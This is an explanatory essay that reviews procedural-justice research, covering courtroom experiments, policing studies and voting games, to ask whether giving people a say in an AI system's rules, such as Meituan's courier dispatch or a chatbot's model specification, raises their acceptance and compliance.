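# Does participation in shaping an AI system's rules raise acceptance and compliance with its decisions?

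## What would it mean for participation to raise acceptance of an AI system?

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, rather than of the outcome. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in courts, policing and workplaces. One of their best-known claims is that people accept and obey decisions more readily when they had a say beforehand. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, summarise the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply with the law if they thought the process was fair.

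AI systems now assign work, remove posts and refuse requests, usually under rules that a company wrote alone. If the claim also holds for these systems, people should be more willing to accept their decisions when outsiders have helped shape the rules. Testing this requires defining both terms, since "participation" can mean anything from filling in a survey to holding a veto, and "acceptance" can mean an opinion or an action.

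Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, handles more than 60 million orders a day. Every 30 seconds, its software matches each city's new orders to couriers. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, by Meituan engineers Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), describes three steps. The software first predicts the route each courier would ride with the new order added. It then scores every pairing of order and courier, for instance on how late the food would arrive and how much further the courier would travel. Finally, it searches for the set of assignments with the best total score.

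The aims behind those scores conflict, so each carries a weight. The engineers set a target for each aim from past performance, and the weight goes up when results fall short of the target:

new weight = γ × shortfall + (1 − γ) × old weight

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight responds. Managers who want to favour one aim can raise its target, so whoever sets the targets decides how much a customer's wait counts against a courier's extra kilometre. The engineers drew on couriers' knowledge by interviewing experienced couriers and training part of the software on couriers' delivery records, but they describe no role for couriers in choosing the targets.

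### Legitimacy, acceptance and compliance

Perceived legitimacy is a belief about a decision-maker or a rule, such as a courier's belief that a platform has the right to assign orders through an app. Martin and Waldman give two standard definitions of legitimacy. The broad one, from the sociologist Mark Suchman, is that an action is legitimate if people see it as proper by the norms they share. Tyler's narrower one is a felt obligation to obey voluntarily. Acceptance is a stated willingness to live with a decision or use a system, which surveys can measure. Compliance is observed behaviour that follows the rule or decision, such as the courier taking an order.

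Compliance can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with legitimacy. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) analyses 654,343 offers that Meituan made to 4,955 couriers over eight days in October 2022. Couriers accepted 89.1% of the offers, and 30.7% of couriers never declined one. They may have thought the system fair, or they may have needed the money. The records contain places, times and whether the courier took the order, so they don't show why couriers accepted. Interviews with drivers on other platforms give reason to doubt that high compliance reflects legitimacy. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a driver in Nairobi describes accepting trips to places that felt unsafe because refusals lower a driver's rating, and a low rating can lead to less work. A courier who thinks the system fair may also decline an order for an unrelated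 reason, such as a flat tyre.

Compliance also means different things on different systems. It can mean that a delivery worker takes the assigned job, that a social network user stops posting what the rules ban, or that a chatbot user accepts a refusal without trying to get around it by rewording the request or inventing a cover story. A courier who refuses a job may lose income, while a chatbot user who rewords a question usually loses a few seconds, so a finding about couriers may not hold for chatbot users.

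It also matters which rule people are following, because complying with one can mean breaking another. Meituan's delivery countdown used to keep running while couriers waited at traffic lights, and Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that many ran red lights to meet the platform's deadline.

### Forms of participation, from weak to strong

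Being consulted gives people voice, the chance to state their views before a decision, with or without power over the result. Meituan has announced quarterly roundtables on its algorithms with riders, merchants, users and academics, according to ChinaTravelNews. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated management systems, but in both cases the company still decides.

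A vote gives participants more say if the result is binding. Couriers might choose between two ways of weighing distance against lateness, though whoever wrote the options has already limited what they can decide. Participants who draft the rules themselves can raise matters that the company would never have put on a ballot, such as time spent at red lights. Often the drafters are a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate and make recommendations on behalf of a population. The power to consent or veto is stronger still, because a rule does not take effect until couriers agree to it. Finally, people can sit on a panel that decides cases. In content moderation, a panel of ordinary users that rules on whether a post stays up is called a digital jury. Its members decide what happens to a particular person, which people cannot do by commenting on draft rules.

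The ranking is rough, because a binding vote among a million couriers gives each of them almost no influence, and a well-run consultation may change more than a vote between two poor options. Researchers therefore often ask what a participant controls. Process control is influence over the inputs or method of a decision, such as which data an algorithm uses. Outcome control is influence over the result, such as the power to adjust or refuse it. Being able to decline an order gives a Meituan courier some outcome control but no process control.

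Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find room for collective decisions at each stage of developing a machine-learning system, starting with whether to build it at all. Later decisions include choosing the training data, labelling examples and setting the training objective. Couriers who help to tune a dispatch algorithm, for example, have usually had no say in whether it should be built.

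Having a say in the general rules differs from having a say in one's own case, and the European directive provides for each separately. Platforms consult workers' representatives on the design of the system, but where workers have no representatives, the platform need only inform them. A person affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. This kind of appeal may well make a bad decision easier to accept. In nine surveys, Martin and Waldman asked people to judge short descriptions of algorithmic decisions by companies. An appeal process raised perceived legitimacy when the outcome was bad, although most of the gain vanished if the algorithm had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor such as race. However, the respondents were judging decisions they had only read about, and the result is not evidence that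 helping to write the rules has the same effect as an appeal.

### How written rules reach a chatbot

Developers set out a chatbot's general rules in a document called a model specification or an AI constitution, which they use to train the model or check it. One example is the Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a brutal roast of themselves.

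Writing a rule down does not by itself change what a model does. A model's behaviour depends on many numerical settings, which training adjusts. Staff use the written rules to produce example answers and scoring guides, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that fit them. Staff then test the model on scenarios and compare its answers with the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still depart from its written rules, the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules or teach something that contradicts them. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

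This matters for participation because OpenAI, like some other developers, has sought public input on its rules. Suppose that input changes a sentence in the document. Users will meet the change only if it survives training. Most of them will never read the document, and their acceptance will depend on the answers they get. (A model that follows its specification is sometimes said to "comply" with it. Compliance here always means the behaviour of people.)

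### Three audiences

The people who take part are the most likely to feel they had a say, but they are nearly always few. Meituan has 7.45 million delivery workers, according to company figures reported by Sixth Tone. If 100 different riders attended each quarterly roundtable, about one in 18,600 would take part in a year.

People who know about the process but didn't take part are a larger group. A courier who hears that other couriers shaped a rule might trust it more, or might suspect that the company picked agreeable couriers. The reaction depends on what the courier has heard and believes about the process.

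Some people bound by an AI system's rules never hear that others helped shape them. They probably make up most of the workforce on a platform like Meituan, where some 48% of riders work fewer than 30 days a year. Participation can affect these riders only by changing the rules themselves or through the example of colleagues who follow them. An experiment on participants therefore does not show how participation affects everyone else bound by the rules.

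### What a good test must separate

MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meituan and two rivals agreed to ease the pressure their algorithms put on riders, after talks in Beijing with couriers, academics and lawmakers. The new delivery timer allows for time at red lights, and the app shows riders how much time it has added. If a survey the following month had found riders more content, the talks would be a poor explanation, because riders in Suzhou had been using the new timer since 31 July, two weeks before the Beijing meeting. Even if the timer had been introduced after the talks, four other things could account for the result.

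One problem is self-selection, which distorts results when people who choose to take part already differ from those who do not. A rider who gives up an afternoon's earnings to discuss an algorithm may already have been unusually loyal to the company, or unusually angry at it. Votes have the same problem because people who vote for a rule may have been inclined to follow it anyway. Economists who study voting in laboratory games try to remove such differences between voters. The democracy effect is the extra compliance that remains because the rule won a vote.

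Outcome favourability, the extent to which a decision gives people what they wanted, is just as hard to separate from the effect of participation. In *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed*, Ji (2026) interviewed a Meituan rider in Beijing who praises the reformed algorithm. The rider used to carry up to 12 orders at once and now carries six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines and no penalty for lateness. Riders might like these changes no matter who wrote the rules. Losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision by people whose preferred option lost, is a harder test of whether participation raises acceptance.

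Participation may also produce better rules, which are easier to follow. A delivery rider whose time limit allows for red lights has less reason to run them, whether the change came from riders or from an engineer working alone. Better rules are a benefit of consulting people who know the work, and that may be enough for a manager who only wants fewer accidents. But if people comply more because the rules are better, that isn't evidence that having a say changes how they respond to a given rule.

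Greater transparency is the remaining rival explanation, because people who help shape rules learn how they work, and companies that open up a process tend to publish more about it. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) describes a Meituan package that promised both clearer dispatch systems and broader consultation. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe an EU directive that combines consultation with duties to explain automated systems and a presumption that many platform workers are employees. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Comparing couriers in those four countries with couriers elsewhere would mix the effect of consultation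 with the effects of the law's other provisions.

The best remedy is random assignment, in which a researcher decides by lot who gets a say, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Platforms already run trials of this general kind. Liang and colleagues tested one change to the dispatch software in nine cities, for at least two weeks in each, and measured punctuality and distance. A trial of participation would let one group of couriers help to write a rule, then give a second group the identical rule with the identical explanation. Any remaining difference between the groups could not come from the quality of the rule or from transparency. If some of the invited couriers stayed away, the researcher would have to compare everyone invited with everyone not invited to avoid self-selection. That comparison dilutes the result. If a quarter of those invited attend, the average effect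 across the whole invited group is only a quarter of the effect on those who attended.

To compare results from studies that use different scales, researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

effect size = (average with a say − average without) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose couriers rate a rule's fairness from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Couriers who had a say in the rule give it 4.6 on average, and the others give it 4.3. Dividing the 0.3-point difference by 1.5 gives an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average courier who had a say rates the rule higher than about 58% of those who didn't. An effect of 0.5 would raise that figure to 69%, and one of 0.8 to 79%. Psychologists commonly call effects of these three sizes small, medium and large.

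Percentage points are easier to read for behaviour that either happens or does not, but the starting level limits the possible increase. Where couriers already accept 89.1% of offers, perfect compliance would add only 10.9 points. A researcher looking for an effect of participation at Meituan would do better to count how often riders stop at red lights.

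## Why would having a say make people accept a decision?

The claim goes back to mock trials that the social psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their students ran in the early 1970s. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), the group found that disputants think a procedure is fairer if they can express their views and argue their case, even when the outcome is bad for them. Others later argued that people are more likely to obey decisions they think were made fairly, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

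### The courtroom experiments

Thibaut and Walker wanted to know which of two kinds of trial better served justice. In the adversary trials of Britain and America, lawyers for each side present the evidence. In the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe, as the researchers modelled them, the court presents most of it. In both, a third party gives the verdict. Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments in the book *Procedural Justice* (1975). Diamond and Zeisel go through it chapter by chapter in *Book Review* (1977).

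One experiment put students through a mock trial for business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each student went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial, heard a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and rated how fair and satisfying the trial was. Both the students on trial and observers with nothing at stake favoured the adversary version. Because the researchers varied the verdict separately from the procedure, they could tell whether people liked the procedure or just winning.

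A follow-up study separately tested three features that set the adversary trial apart from the experiment's inquisitorial trial: it has two lawyers instead of one, the defendant's lawyer works for the defendant rather than the court, and the defendant chooses that lawyer. Adding any one of these features raised the satisfaction of the students on trial by the same amount. Observers responded only to the addition of a second lawyer, which is slight evidence that participation may not impress people who took no part.

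Thibaut and Walker came to think that the most important feature of a procedure was how it divided control between the disputants and the decision-maker. In a trial, process control covers what evidence the judge hears and how, and outcome control, which they called decision control, covers the verdict. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976), which Thibaut and Walker co-wrote, reviews the group's earlier results. People tended to prefer procedures that gave disputants ample opportunity to present evidence but left the decision to a third party, so disputants may care more about being heard than about controlling the outcome.

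Self-interest influenced these preferences. Students whose side had the weaker evidence were keener on adversary trials and bargaining, while students with the stronger evidence were more willing to let the court investigate. But both groups liked the adversary trial best. So did students who did not yet know which side the evidence would favour, a condition the researchers borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance".

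Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted that the results would generalize. The subjects were college students, who may be less willing than other adults to let someone else decide. The inquisitorial trials were also very unrealistic, since lawyers in real European courts oppose each other and question witnesses too. One result also fit the theory poorly. Thibaut and Walker expected disputants to feel less in control when the judge took a very active part, but an active judge had no effect on how just people thought the trial was.

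The theory also had a limited scope, which is easy to overlook when citing it for AI. In a 1978 article that *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* summarises, Thibaut and Walker separated disputes about what is true from disputes about who should get what. They recommended giving the parties control over the process when interests conflict, but thought an investigator was better at finding the truth. How long a Meituan courier needs to cross a junction is a question of fact, so their case for a say applies instead to conflicts of interest, such as how many minutes of a customer's time should count as much as one extra kilometre of riding.

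### Voice that comes too late

Thibaut and Walker explained their results by proposing that people want to control the evidence because it helps them get a fair verdict. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), cites later studies that cast doubt on this. Some found that process control affected perceived fairness more than decision control did, and one found that only process control mattered. But evidence can sway a judge, so even people who care only about the verdict have reason to want process control. Testing whether people also value having a say for its own sake requires a situation in which they can speak but cannot change the result.

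The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set a goal for how much of a scheduling task undergraduates should get done. One group gave their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. A second group gave theirs only afterward, when they could no longer change it. A third group had no chance to comment. Within each group, some students also received information relevant to the task, some irrelevant information and some none. The researchers then asked the students how fair they thought the procedure was and how much control they felt they had.

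Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those with no voice. Relevant information also raised the ratings, but the researchers varied it separately, so it can't account for the effect of voice.

Students felt that speaking after the decision was fairer than not speaking at all, which suggests that people value a say for more than the chance to change the decision. The students who spoke too late may have imagined that they had some influence, but feelings of control explained only part of the effect of voice on fairness.

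Influence still mattered, since speaking before the decision raised perceived fairness more than speaking after it. But that difference could also reflect politeness, because it is more polite to ask people before deciding. The main result is also limited to perceived fairness in a single session with little at stake. It doesn't show that people obey a rule better after a chance to comment on it, or that they still feel fairly treated once they see that nobody ever acts on their comments.

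### What people might get from a say

Researchers have proposed several reasons why having a say matters, and each implies something different about who would accept an AI system's rules. One is that people who control the process can steer the result in their favour. Cropanzano et al. (2001), in a review of research on fairness at work, call this the instrumental model, and *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to algorithms. If this were the only reason, having a say would increase acceptance only as far as people expected it to affect the result. An advisory roundtable would lose its effect once riders concluded that the company ignored it.

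On the relational model, people take being heard as a sign that they matter to the group and that those in charge respect them. The late-speaking students fit this account well. If it is right, voice can help even without any influence, provided the listening seems sincere, and the effect depends heavily on who is listening. A courier who explains a dangerous junction to a manager may feel respected, but may not if they type the same explanation into a feedback form and get an automatic reply. Cropanzano and colleagues add a moral model, in which people care about fairness as a matter of principle. That would give even outsiders a reason to prefer rules made with the people affected.

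The remaining explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" even without legally owning it. The management scholars Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks argued in 2001 that this feeling grows when people control a thing, come to know it closely and put something of themselves into it. Applied to rules, the theory predicts that drafting them should raise acceptance more than commenting on them, and that people will defend the particular rule they worked on without necessarily thinking better of the company. It predicts little effect on people who didn't take part. Ownership explains the 1990 experiment poorly, since the participants who spoke after the goal was set had contributed nothing to it, but that experiment did not involve writing rules, where ownership is most likely to matter.

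Evidence from outside the laboratory does not clearly favour one explanation. Brian Cawley, Lisa Keeping and Paul Levy (1998) pooled field studies of performance appraisals at work. Employees' reactions to an appraisal were more closely related to being able to express their views than to having influence over the result, which favours the relational model. In *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a doctoral thesis on policing, Posch analysed a field trial and several experiments and found that fair treatment affected legitimacy through people's personal sense of power, not their sense of belonging to a group. This fits the control explanation better than the relational one, though a person can also feel powerful because an official has shown them respect. More than one explanation is probably true, and how much each matters probably depends on the setting.

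### Tyler's Chicago study

Tyler extended the idea from fairness to obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In the spring of 1984, Tyler's interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 people in Chicago, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. Hamilton (1991), in a review of the book titled *Understanding Legal Compliance*, explains the appeal of this kind of panel study. Researchers can't ethically arrange for the police to treat people badly, but they can track people's opinions before and after encounters that happen on their own.

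In the first round of interviews, 652 people had dealt with the police or courts in the previous year. Just under half had called the police for help, 31% had been in a police stop and 23% had gone to court. According to Tyler's 1988 article on these interviews, 42% said they'd had "a great deal" of opportunity to present their problem or case, and 28% said "not much". Only 19% said they'd had "a great deal" of influence over the decision, while 49% said "not much".

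Many people therefore felt heard without feeling that they had decided anything. Still, the two answers tended to go together, with a correlation of .56 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Tyler merged them into a single measure of representation for that analysis, and it was one of seven factors, including honesty and freedom from bias, that independently shaped how fair people thought the authorities had been. The merged measure cannot show whether the benefit came from speaking or from influence, a question the 1990 experiment could address.

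Fairness mattered a good deal for how people felt. Tyler first predicted people's satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities from how favourable their outcome and treatment had been. Adding their judgments of fairness explained another 24% of the variation on average, whereas adding favourability to a prediction based on fairness explained only about 1% more. These figures somewhat overstate the importance of procedure, because the fairness judgments covered the outcome as well as the process, and people who thought one was fair usually thought the other was too.

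To measure compliance, Tyler asked people how often they had broken six everyday laws, including those against speeding, illegal parking, littering and shoplifting. *Obeying the Law in America* reports that people's own sense of right and wrong had the strongest influence on whether they obeyed, followed by legitimacy. Both mattered independently of the perceived risk of punishment. According to the book, having a voice makes a procedure seem fair, fair procedures make an authority seem legitimate, and people obey authorities they think legitimate.

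All of this relies on what people said in telephone interviews, and people who like to think of themselves as law-abiding may both praise the police and forget their own parking offences. Hamilton, who was sympathetic, also pointed out that statistical models like Tyler's are theories about how the answers are related, and that other models may fit the same answers equally well. The panel results came from the smallest samples, with only 291 people reporting a substantial encounter in the second round, and Hamilton thought these results most needed replication.

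### Would changing the procedure change behaviour?

By 2015 the theory had influenced policy. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, Tyler et al. (2015) presented the move from threatening people with punishment to earning legitimacy as a striking example of psychology improving public policy. The same year, the US President's Task Force on 21st Century Policing told police departments that people are more likely to obey when they think those enforcing the law have the right to tell them what to do.

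In a 2017 exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to think them legitimate and report obeying the law more. But they objected that nobody had established that changing how the police treat people would change either belief or behaviour. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) describes how the causation might run the other way: people who already consider the police legitimate may see their conduct as fair, or law-abiding people may see the police as both fair and legitimate. Most of the supporting studies questioned people only once, so they could not show which came first.

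A third factor may also explain both why people feel fairly treated and why they comply. A man whose family trusted the police might see a curt officer as businesslike, consider the police legitimate and pay for his parking, all because of how he grew up. Teaching the officer to listen would change none of that. This is Nagin and Telep's main argument in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). They say that people's views of authority build up over a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, and that one encounter is unlikely to shift them much.

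This doubt predates the exchange. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993) describes an experiment designed to determine whether perceived procedural justice affects an institution's legitimacy or the reverse. The experiment found no evidence that perceived procedural justice influences legitimacy.

Tyler replied that experiments in social psychology and management gave plausible grounds for applying the model to the police, but he granted that little research had tested it in policing. Nagin and Telep welcomed the concession, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about what to tell policymakers. Tyler thought the evidence from other fields was good enough to act on, while Nagin and Telep wanted its weakness stated openly. Three years later, Nagin and Telep still saw no proof of a causal link to compliance, though they were encouraged by newer studies of police training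 and of community policing that included elements of procedural justice.

Randomised studies since then have supported parts of the chain. Posch's thesis concludes that most of its causal evidence fits the theory, and that a felt duty to obey affects compliance with the law. But in the field trial among its sources, Scottish traffic officers followed a procedural justice script at some sites, and drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them fell at those sites relative to the others. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran the trial and reported this result in 2015. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice* gave 2,003 American adults a written account of a traffic stop and varied how the officer behaved. Better treatment went with greater perceived legitimacy but made no difference to compliance, which in a study of this type means what people say they would do.

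In the most relevant trial, *Reforming the Police through Procedural Justice Training*, David Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned officers in three American cities to an intensive course or to no course, and tracked 120 high-crime locations. Crime fell by 14% where the trained officers worked, compared with the other locations, and those officers made far fewer arrests. But residents there did not rate the police as more legitimate, so the change in procedure seemed to change behaviour, though not in the way Tyler's theory describes. The course taught officers to be respectful and neutral as well as to let people speak, so the trial can't show how much letting people speak contributed.

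Participation could do more to increase compliance with AI rules than with criminal law. Nagin and Telep doubt that fair treatment will reduce violence and theft because nearly everyone already considers those acts wrong, whatever they think of the police. Tyler notes that many Americans see nothing immoral in breaking parking rules or copying software. The rules of delivery apps and chatbots are often more like parking rules. Few people feel a moral duty to accept a badly paid order or to stop asking a question a chatbot has refused to answer, so their compliance could depend more on whether they see the rule-maker as legitimate. That is a reason to test the idea on AI systems, though it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be.

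### From one's own case to everyone's rules

The people in these studies mostly had a say in something that was about to happen to them, such as a verdict, a work goal or a police officer's decision. Helping to write an AI system's rules is different. Someone who joins a panel on a chatbot's behaviour is discussing requests that other people will make, and may never be affected by the rule. A courier who helps to set a delivery deadline will be affected by it, but so will millions of others who want different things.

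In the Chicago study, Tyler asked people how police officers and judges had handled their problems, and whether they obeyed laws against littering or speeding. The respondents hadn't written those laws, so their answers concern how authorities apply rules rather than how rules are drafted. Hamilton concluded from Tyler's book that authorities can keep public support through hard times by convincing people that the rules are "being drafted and administered fairly", but the part about drafting is Hamilton's inference.

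The step from having a say in a hearing to having a say in the rules may well be sound. The students behind Rawls's veil came closest to being rule-makers, because they chose among procedures before knowing which side they would be on, and they still wanted both sides to have a hearing. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that process control over an algorithm can mean influencing its rules and logic as well as choosing its data. They also point out a difficulty that defendants in mock trials did not face. When an algorithm divides work or goods among a group, its designers must decide how much control each member gets, whereas most earlier work on controlling algorithms gave one person control over decisions that affected only that person.

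Speaking up in one's own case can bring influence, respect and a feeling of ownership all at once, but these explanations apply differently when a few hundred people write rules for millions. The drafters may get all three, while everyone else has to rely on the drafters wanting the same things, or take the drafters' presence as a sign of respect for people like them. Economists have tested rule-making more directly, with games in which players vote on a rule and then choose whether to follow it.

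## Do people follow a rule more when they voted for it?

These games pay players according to what they do, so they measure compliance as behaviour with money at stake. They also deal better with self-selection than field studies do. Pranab Bardhan found that farmers in South India were less likely to break irrigation rules they had written themselves, and Bruno Frey found less tax evasion in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. Voting could explain both results, but so could a public spirit that leads people to govern themselves and to obey. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, point out that this problem remains even when groups are formed at random in a laboratory, because the groups that vote for a rule still contain more people who like it. They designed their experiment to avoid this.

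### A fine that players could vote for

The experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Players could vote for a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperator. Fifty points were worth a dollar.

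| Your choice | Other player's choice | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. With the fine, cooperating is slightly better against a cooperator (50 points to 48), but defecting is still much better against a defector (40 to 10). Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then pays more on average only if

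50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94%. Self-interested players will therefore cooperate under the fine only if they are nearly certain of each other, and a vote might help to make them so.

The players' instructions labeled the two actions 1 and 2 and did not mention a fine. Nobody told the players to cooperate, so "compliance" here means choosing the action that the fine encourages.

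The 276 players, all undergraduates at Brown University, were in fixed groups of four, and each round paired them with a random member of their group. After ten rounds without the fine, only 7% were still cooperating. Everyone then voted on whether to introduce it, and 53% voted in favour. For each group, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke ties. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. Players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted each way. Then they played ten more rounds.

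Because even the players whom the computer overruled had voted, the researchers could compare people who had cast the same vote and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether their group had chosen it. These are the cooperation rates in the first round after the vote, for groups with the fine:

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
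| Voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Supporters cooperated much more when their group had chosen the fine. Opponents behaved the same either way, though only 17 of them were in groups that chose it, which is too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. In groups without a fine, 24% of supporters cooperated whether or not the computer had counted their votes.

### Separating selection from the democracy effect

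The raw gap between the two columns is 22 points, but some of it reflects who was in the groups. Supporters made up 76% of players where the group chose the fine and 52% where the computer imposed it, and supporters cooperated more in both cases. The gap can be split like this:

raw gap = selection + democracy effect

selection = difference in supporters' share × (supporters' cooperation − opponents' cooperation, under an imposed fine)

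democracy effect = supporters' share × supporters' gain + opponents' share × opponents' gain

A "gain" is cooperation under a chosen fine minus cooperation under an imposed one, and the shares in the last line are those in the groups that chose the fine. With the experiment's figures:

selection = (0.764 − 0.516) × (57.6 − 41.9) = 3.9 points

democracy effect = 0.764 × (81.8 − 57.6) + 0.236 × (41.2 − 41.9) = 18.3 points

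Selection therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

Dal Bó and colleagues split the 55-point difference in cooperation between groups that voted the fine in and groups that voted it down. They attribute 8% of it to selection, 66% to the fine itself and 26%, about 14 points, to the group having chosen the fine (their published cooperation rates imply about 15 points). Their estimate is lower than 18.3 because they subtract the small effect of counting votes in groups that ended up with no fine. On their figures, the fine raised cooperation by 36 points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when players chose it.

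A stricter test uses only the groups that tied two to two in the vote, where chance decided whether the fine applied. Over the ten rounds, cooperation averaged 51.7% under a chosen fine and 43.5% under an imposed one. The difference is in the same direction, but it comes from 11 groups and could easily be luck.

Everyone under an imposed fine had just voted and then learned that the computer had ignored the vote, so some of the gap may come from annoyance at being overruled. A company that wrote its rules without asking anyone would not cause that annoyance.

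Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, raise this concern and propose a method that needs no vote in the comparison groups. It averages the behaviour of supporters and opponents in the groups that chose the fine, weighting each by its share of all voters. This estimates how a typical mix of people would behave under a chosen rule, which researchers can then compare with behaviour under an imposed one.

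They first applied the method to the Brown data, including some extra sessions. Where groups had chosen the fine, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Supporters were 75% of the players in those groups but only 53.1% of all voters, so the calculation is:

0.531 × 80 + 0.469 × 40 ≈ 61.25%

democracy effect = 61.25 − 47.92 = 13.3 points

The raw gap in these data was 22.1 points. The new estimate is lower than 18.3 points mainly because it weights opponents, who hardly responded to the vote, by their full share of the population. The new estimate is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to hold a vote, but it is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 6.5 points.

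The method works only if the members of a group vote independently of one another. That was roughly true of students grouped by a computer, but it is unlikely among neighbours or colleagues. When the researchers simulated groups whose members resembled each other and where democracy had no effect, the method still produced a significant result about 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### How long the effect lasts

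Among supporters at Brown, the estimated effect stayed between 20 and 32 points in all ten rounds after the vote, although the estimates for three rounds were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Opponents took longer to respond. Their estimated effect was zero in the first round, reached 31 points by the third, and faded after the sixth. Dal Bó and colleagues think this was partly because opponents in groups that had chosen the fine kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

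Voting may also change behaviour beyond the rule that people voted on. In one experiment, students played in two separate pairs at once. Students who supported a fine and won the vote for it in one pair also contributed more in the other, where the computer had imposed the fine. Opponents of the fine showed no clear change in either pair. But all of these changes took place within a single session, and the Brown sessions lasted little more than half an hour, so they cannot show whether a courier who voted for a rule would still follow it months later.

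### Mild fines and the signal in a vote

A vote can raise compliance more when the penalty alone is too weak to change behaviour. Tyran and Feld showed this in an experiment, first reported in the 2002 working paper *Why People Obey the Law* (also the title of Tyler's book) and published in 2006 as *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*. Students at the University of St. Gallen played once, in anonymous groups of three. Each received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot paid half a point to each member, so the group received 1.5 points but the contributor got only 0.5 back.

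The rule required everyone to contribute all 20 points. A player who contributed nothing saved 10 points, so the severe fine of 14 points made breaking the rule unprofitable, but the mild fine of 4 did not. When the experimenters imposed the mild fine, contributions averaged 38% of the maximum, only slightly more than the 30% without any fine. When a majority voted for the mild fine, contributions averaged 64%. Voting could add little under the severe fine because contributions already averaged 93% when it was imposed, compared with 96% when it was chosen.

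Selection is an unlikely explanation here, because supporters and opponents of the mild fine behaved alike. Supporters contributed 62% and opponents 68% when it passed, compared with 17% and 23% when it failed. The opponents' response contrasts with the Brown result, where the group's choice of the fine did not at first make people who had voted against it cooperate more.

Tyran and Feld think a vote for the fine signaled that the voter would cooperate. They asked players to predict the others' contributions and paid them for correct predictions. Players expected about 25% of the maximum if neither of the other two had voted for the mild fine, and about 95% if both had. Players who expected more from others also contributed more themselves. Many people are willing to cooperate if others will, and a vote to fine free riders suggests that the voter does not plan to free ride. Players' own generosity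 could also explain their expectations, since generous people may assume that others are generous.

Dal Bó and colleagues found less support for signalling. In 2009 they ran more sessions, with 148 students, and told players whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. Under an imposed fine, 62.5% of supporters who knew of at least two votes in favour cooperated, compared with 82% in groups that had chosen the fine. This suggests that information about other people's votes explains only about a fifth of the democracy effect. Supporters with lower maths scores also responded far more to having chosen the fine than those with higher scores, which is odd if the effect depends on working out what a vote reveals about others.

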